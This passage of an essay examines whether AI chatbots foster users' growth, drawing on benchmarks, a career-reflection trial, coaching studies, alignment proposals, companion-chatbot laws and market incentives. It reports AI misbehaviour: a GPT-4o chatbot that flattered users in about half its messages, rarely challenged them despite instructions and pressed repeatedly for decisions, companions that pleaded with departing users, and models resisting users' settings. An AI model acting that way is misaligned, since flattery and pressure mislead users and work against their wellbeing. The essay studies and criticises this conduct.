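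Both companies admit that their models fall short of these documents. OpenAI usually writes the Spec to describe behaviour up to three months ahead, and lists ways training can teach models behaviour it doesn't intend. It has published a set of test scenarios and reports that newer models comply better. These are the company's own tests of its own models, and they assess the replies but not their effects on users.

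Independent tests are scarcer. In HumanAgencyBench (2025), Sturgeon and colleagues used language models to write users' requests and grade assistants' replies. Two of its six measures are whether an assistant encourages learning and whether it maintains social boundaries. Support for users' agency was low to moderate overall and varied a lot between companies. Anthropic's models scored highest overall but lowest on avoiding the manipulation of users' values. More capable models weren't consistently better. A company's models can therefore do well on one part of growth and badly on another, which a single score would hide. The benchmark judges only what assistants write to simulated users.

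### A reflective chatbot against a plain form

In one experiment, Serena Soh and colleagues gave young adults a four-day programme of career reflection. On successive days, participants chose a career goal, picked an obstacle and a strategy for dealing with it, planned three steps, and imagined their future selves. The researchers randomly assigned them to do this in conversation with GPT-4o or by typing answers to nearly identical questions in an online form. Everyone completed surveys before and after the programme, each day during it, and a month later.

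The researchers ran the trial first with 165 students and then with a national sample, in which 224 people finished. Both the chatbot and the form helped people from day to day. But in the national sample, people who talked with the chatbot ended up less settled than those who filled in the form. The table gives standardised coefficients, where 0 means no difference and 0.1 is a small one.

| Outcome | Chatbot compared with form |
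|---|---|
| Exploring a career choice in depth | −0.08 |
| Identifying with the choice | −0.07 |
| Committing to a career | −0.07 |
| Sense of meaning and purpose | −0.08 |
| Doubt about one's career | +0.04 |
| Flexibility about careers | +0.06 |
| Exploring a range of careers, one month later | +0.13 |

Whether this is worse depends partly on what one wants for a 25-year-old. Someone who is still exploring a month later may be avoiding a decision, or may have been about to make the wrong one. The programme aimed at both exploration and commitment, and the chatbot shifted people towards exploration. The small drop in meaning and purpose is harder to defend.

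Soh and colleagues suggested that writing alone gives people a stronger sense of autonomy, because the reflections feel like their own. The trial didn't measure whether participants lost autonomy, so this remained a guess. In *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked*, Nepal, Soh and colleagues (2027) examined the transcripts to see what the chatbot had done. They used language models to classify all 17,930 messages between 185 participants and the chatbot, and checked the models' labels against those of two human coders.

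In the larger study, the researchers told the chatbot not to be overly agreeable, not to validate everything automatically, and to ask "gently challenging" questions. It still praised or reassured people in 52% of its messages, or about a third not counting brief openers such as "Great". It challenged them in 1.2%, and 55% of participants were never challenged. Asking for challenge apparently made no difference, since the rate was 1.1% in the student study, where the instructions hadn't mentioned it.

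The praise also depended little on what people said. It followed about half of their messages whether they were exploring options, describing a bad day or typing a few words, but it followed 67% of the messages in which they committed to something.

The chatbot obeyed some simpler instructions. It kept 72% of its replies within the two-sentence limit and used its scripted endings almost every time. Nepal and colleagues conclude that it followed only rules that anyone could check from the transcript. But it also broke some rules of that kind. In the student study, it was supposed to ask one question at a time but asked several in 39% of its messages.

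Flattery was not linked to any harm, even though some participants received three times as much praise as others. Everyone received some praise, so the study can't show how people would have done without it. Nobody can score the merits of a stranger's career plan, so the researchers also couldn't measure whether the chatbot agreed with bad ideas.

Pressure to decide, however, was associated with a worse outcome. The form asked for each decision once and accepted whatever people typed. The chatbot asked each person for a decision an average of ten times over the four days, and nearly half of those messages also included praise. When people wouldn't choose, it almost always asked again. Just over half of those exchanges then ended in a commitment, but the wording of these commitments rated only 3.8 on a five-point scale of certainty, compared with 4.3 or more for other commitments. Participants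 who received more of these demands reported more doubt at the end, even after accounting for their initial doubt.

This link was the only one of 32 that held up after correction for the number of tests, and it is based on 107 people. The researchers could not rule out that indecisive people both drew more demands from the chatbot and ended up with more doubt. They had also predicted that people under more pressure would keep more careers open and feel more torn by other people's opinions, but neither happened. By the one-month follow-up, nothing the chatbot had done predicted how people fared. Pressure is therefore a plausible cause, which another experiment should test by deliberately varying it.

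The trial casts doubt on the idea that a well-meant paragraph of instructions can produce growth. The chatbot didn't challenge people as instructed, but it did follow the instruction to get decisions from them, which may have backfired. Training a chatbot on users' goals would create the same incentive to press for a decision, since nothing can be scored until the user has named a goal. Newer models may follow such instructions better than GPT-4o did in 2025, and principles that shape a model's training, as Anthropic's do, may influence its behavior more strongly than a prompt. A company would have to read transcripts to check either possibility.

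Nepal and colleagues recommend rules that a program could enforce. The chatbot should ask for a decision once and accept "I'm not sure" as an answer. It shouldn't praise an option while asking someone to choose. Because wording alone didn't seem to produce any challenge, they suggest having a second model write one counterpoint per session and counting how many reach the user. These rules could be gamed as well, since a feeble counterpoint counts as much as a good one, but at least someone would notice if the counterpoints stopped.

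### Small studies of AI coaching

*GROW* (Shah, Lalwani and Salam, 2026) describes a coaching chatbot of the same name, an example of what a product built around users' own goals might look like. The chatbot helps university students say what they value, turn it into specific and measurable goals, and revise those goals as their circumstances change. It draws partly on Acceptance and Commitment Therapy, which teaches people to act on their values even when they have difficult thoughts or feelings. It sends calendar and email reminders but never starts a conversation. The student's progress page also points to professional help.

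Shah and colleagues interviewed psychologists and university staff about the coach, then gave it to 30 undergraduates for a week. They wanted to learn how students used it and where it put them off, so the study can't show whether anyone grew. They cite earlier warnings against treating engagement as evidence of benefit. That mistake is easy to make with their coach, because its progress page displays engagement alongside progress.

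*Letters from Future Self* (2025) shows why engagement and growth need to be measured separately. For a week, 36 young adults exchanged letters with their imagined future selves. Some wrote both sides, while others had an AI write the future self's letters. The AI's letters made the exercise more engaging, but the benefits were about the same as those of writing both sides, so a company that measured only engagement would have judged the AI version better.

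Some results are more encouraging. *AI-Guided Value Clarification and Wise Reasoning* (Wen and Ma, 2026), a trial with 111 Chinese students, found that talking through their values with an AI improved students' clarity about those values and their sense of agency, though a questionnaire did more for the quality of their reasoning. These findings come from a conference poster and are hard to reconcile with the career trial, in which the form seemed to give people a firmer sense of direction than the AI did. The results may differ because of how much each AI left to the person. *Reflective Agency*, which examines six popular AI journaling apps, warns that people can lose agency when an app does too much of the reflecting for them.

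### A user who asks only for comfort

Two broader proposals concern what a good conversation partner should aim to do. Kirk and colleagues, who ran the trials of warm and cold chatbots, call theirs socioaffective alignment. AI alignment researchers usually ask whether a system does what people want, and take those wants as given. Kirk and colleagues argue that a long relationship with an AI changes what a person wants, so a well-designed system has to take account of its effect on that person.

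They identify three conflicts that may arise within a person using the AI: between her present comfort and her later wellbeing, between the AI's influence and her freedom to form her own preferences, and between time with the AI and time with people. They suggest looking to Deci and Ryan's account of the needs for autonomy, competence and relatedness. They also warn of "social reward hacking", in which a system uses warmth and other social cues to win ratings or longer conversations at the expense of the user's wellbeing.

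In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, MacAskill says he favours an AI somewhere between one that only follows its user's instructions and one that pursues only its own goals. It would have what he calls prosocial drives, such as helping people reflect on their values, but it wouldn't promote a particular moral view. If someone brought it an ethical dilemma, it would help them think it through without telling them that Kant was right.

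Wiblin objected that many people would find this creepy, especially if they didn't share the designers' values. MacAskill would keep the aims broad and uncontroversial, and nudge people mainly in ways they would approve of if they thought about it. He also takes seriously the argument that an AI with no aims of its own would be safer because it would have no reason to seek power, and he thinks this should be tested by experiment.

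Both proposals are easiest to apply when someone asks for advice. But suppose that on a bad Thursday, Dana tells the chatbot that her friend still hasn't replied, and that she wants ten minutes of company, not advice. A chatbot that asked her to consider her friend's point of view would sound like a scold. On MacAskill's view, it has little reason to ask, because Dana, thinking it over on Friday, would probably say she needed comfort. On Kirk and colleagues' view, one evening of comfort does almost no harm to her later self.

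Both would rule out offering a verdict as comfort. The chatbot can tell Dana that a week of silence is horrible without telling her that her friend never deserved her. This gives her everything she asked for, and it is close to what Rogers asked of therapists.

The proposals give different answers if Dana asks for the same thing forty nights in a row and stops mentioning her sister. Under socioaffective alignment, the pattern is a problem even though each evening is harmless. To detect it, the chatbot would have to keep track of her evenings, which some users would find more disturbing than flattery. The proposal also identifies the conflict between tonight's comfort and next year's friendships but doesn't specify how much of one is worth giving up for the other. MacAskill's middle path depends on what Dana would approve of on reflection. If she says on a calm morning that she knows about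 the pattern and is happy with it, that is a reason to leave her alone.

The AI should probably raise the matter once, on a calm morning, and accept her answer. Repeated prompting would be paternalistic, and the career trial gives some reason to think it wouldn't work.

### What the law requires

Lawmakers have mostly pursued more modest goals than growth. New York's law on AI companions, in force since November 2025, covers systems that simulate a lasting human-like relationship. Operators must remind users that they aren't talking to a human, both at the start of a conversation and every three hours if it continues. They must also have procedures for detecting talk of suicide or self-harm and referring users to crisis services. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day.

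California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, similarly requires companies to tell people that a companion chatbot is not human, but only if a reasonable person might think otherwise. If a company knows that a user is a minor, it must remind them every three hours to take a break. It must also take steps to keep the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images. People harmed by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation. An earlier version of the bill addressed engagement directly by requiring companies to prevent chatbots from giving rewards at unpredictable intervals or encouraging greater use, but lawmakers removed that clause before passing the bill.

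China's rules on human-like AI services took effect in July 2026. The draft that its regulators published in December 2025 came closer than either American law to banning engagement tuning. It forbade providers to design services with the goal of replacing social contact, controlling users' psychology or inducing dependence. It also required services to prompt users to pause after two hours of continuous use, and barred emotional companions from obstructing users who wanted to leave. That last provision would probably have applied to the companions in De Freitas and colleagues' audit that pleaded with departing users to stay.

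None of these requirements would have changed much for Dana. Her conversations last forty minutes, so she would never see a reminder to take a break. She already knows the chatbot is a machine, and Cheng and colleagues found that knowing this didn't protect people from chatbots' flattery. A ban on designing for dependence might cover a companion app whose staff wrote down that aim, but it would be hard to apply to a company that just kept the version people used more.

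The laws try to prevent harm, and a chatbot could obey all of them while drafting every apology Dana makes for ten years. It is mostly right that the laws stop there, because a state that required chatbots to improve their users' characters would have to decide what a good character was, and few people would trust it to. But lawmakers could require more openness without settling that question, by making large companies publish which measures of use they train on and select for, and let outside researchers audit samples of transcripts with users' consent, as Nepal and colleagues did.

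### Could a demanding partner keep its users?

Even a company that wanted to tune its chatbot for growth would face rivals that didn't. When Ibrahim and colleagues let people choose, just over half stayed with the sycophantic chatbot. A company that offered only the challenging kind could lose many of the users who talk to it about personal matters, and they would then get no challenge at all.

The loss might be smaller than this suggests, because some of what people like about agreeable chatbots is harmless. MacAskill read complaints from users who lost access to GPT-4o in 2025 and thought most of them missed its friendliness, not its flattery. Wiblin said in the same conversation that he had stopped using Google's Gemini because its praise bothered him. These are impressions, but Rathje and colleagues' experiments also suggest that a chatbot can be pleasant while giving both sides of a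 question. However, Kirk and colleagues' warmer models were also more sycophantic, so a company would have to deliberately train a model to be warm without being sycophantic.

Paying companies for results could help where results are measurable. Suppose an exam tutor costs £5 a month, plus £60 if the student passes. An agreeable version keeps students for ten months on average and 40% of them pass, which brings in £50 + £24 = £74 per student. A demanding version keeps them for eight months on average but 60% pass, which brings in £40 + £36 = £76. The company earns slightly more from the demanding version, though it also has a reason to turn away weak students. Such a contract couldn't work for Dana's friendships, because paying the company whenever she made up with a friend would reward it for pushing her into hasty apologies, or for reconciling her with people she would be better off leaving.

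Common rules would help most with tactics that companies use only because their rivals do. If every companion app had to let users leave once they said goodbye, none would lose users to a rival by complying. A common rule about challenging users would be much harder to write, since a legal quota of disagreements would produce feeble ones. Companies could still agree to publish results on a shared test of what users can do unaided after some months, so that people who want a demanding partner could find one.

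The most promising remedy is to let users commit themselves in advance. At a calm moment, Dana could tell the chatbot to ask for her own draft before offering one, and to make her wait a day before switching that setting off. Choosing the friction herself would answer much of the worry about paternalism, and a company that offered the option would lose few of the users who didn't want it. Some users already try this, though one user questioned by Skjuve and colleagues complained that recent models resisted the instruction. The career trial makes that complaint plausible, so the company would have to enforce the setting with a separate check on each reply rather than rely on a line in the prompt.

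Most people never change a setting, so the default determines what nearly everyone gets. A company could ask each new user how much disagreement she would like, before she is in a dispute and wants the AI to take her side. It could also decide in advance how much retention it is willing to lose, perhaps 1%, for a version whose users do better on their own six months later. Otherwise, it will reject that version whenever a test shows slightly lower retention.
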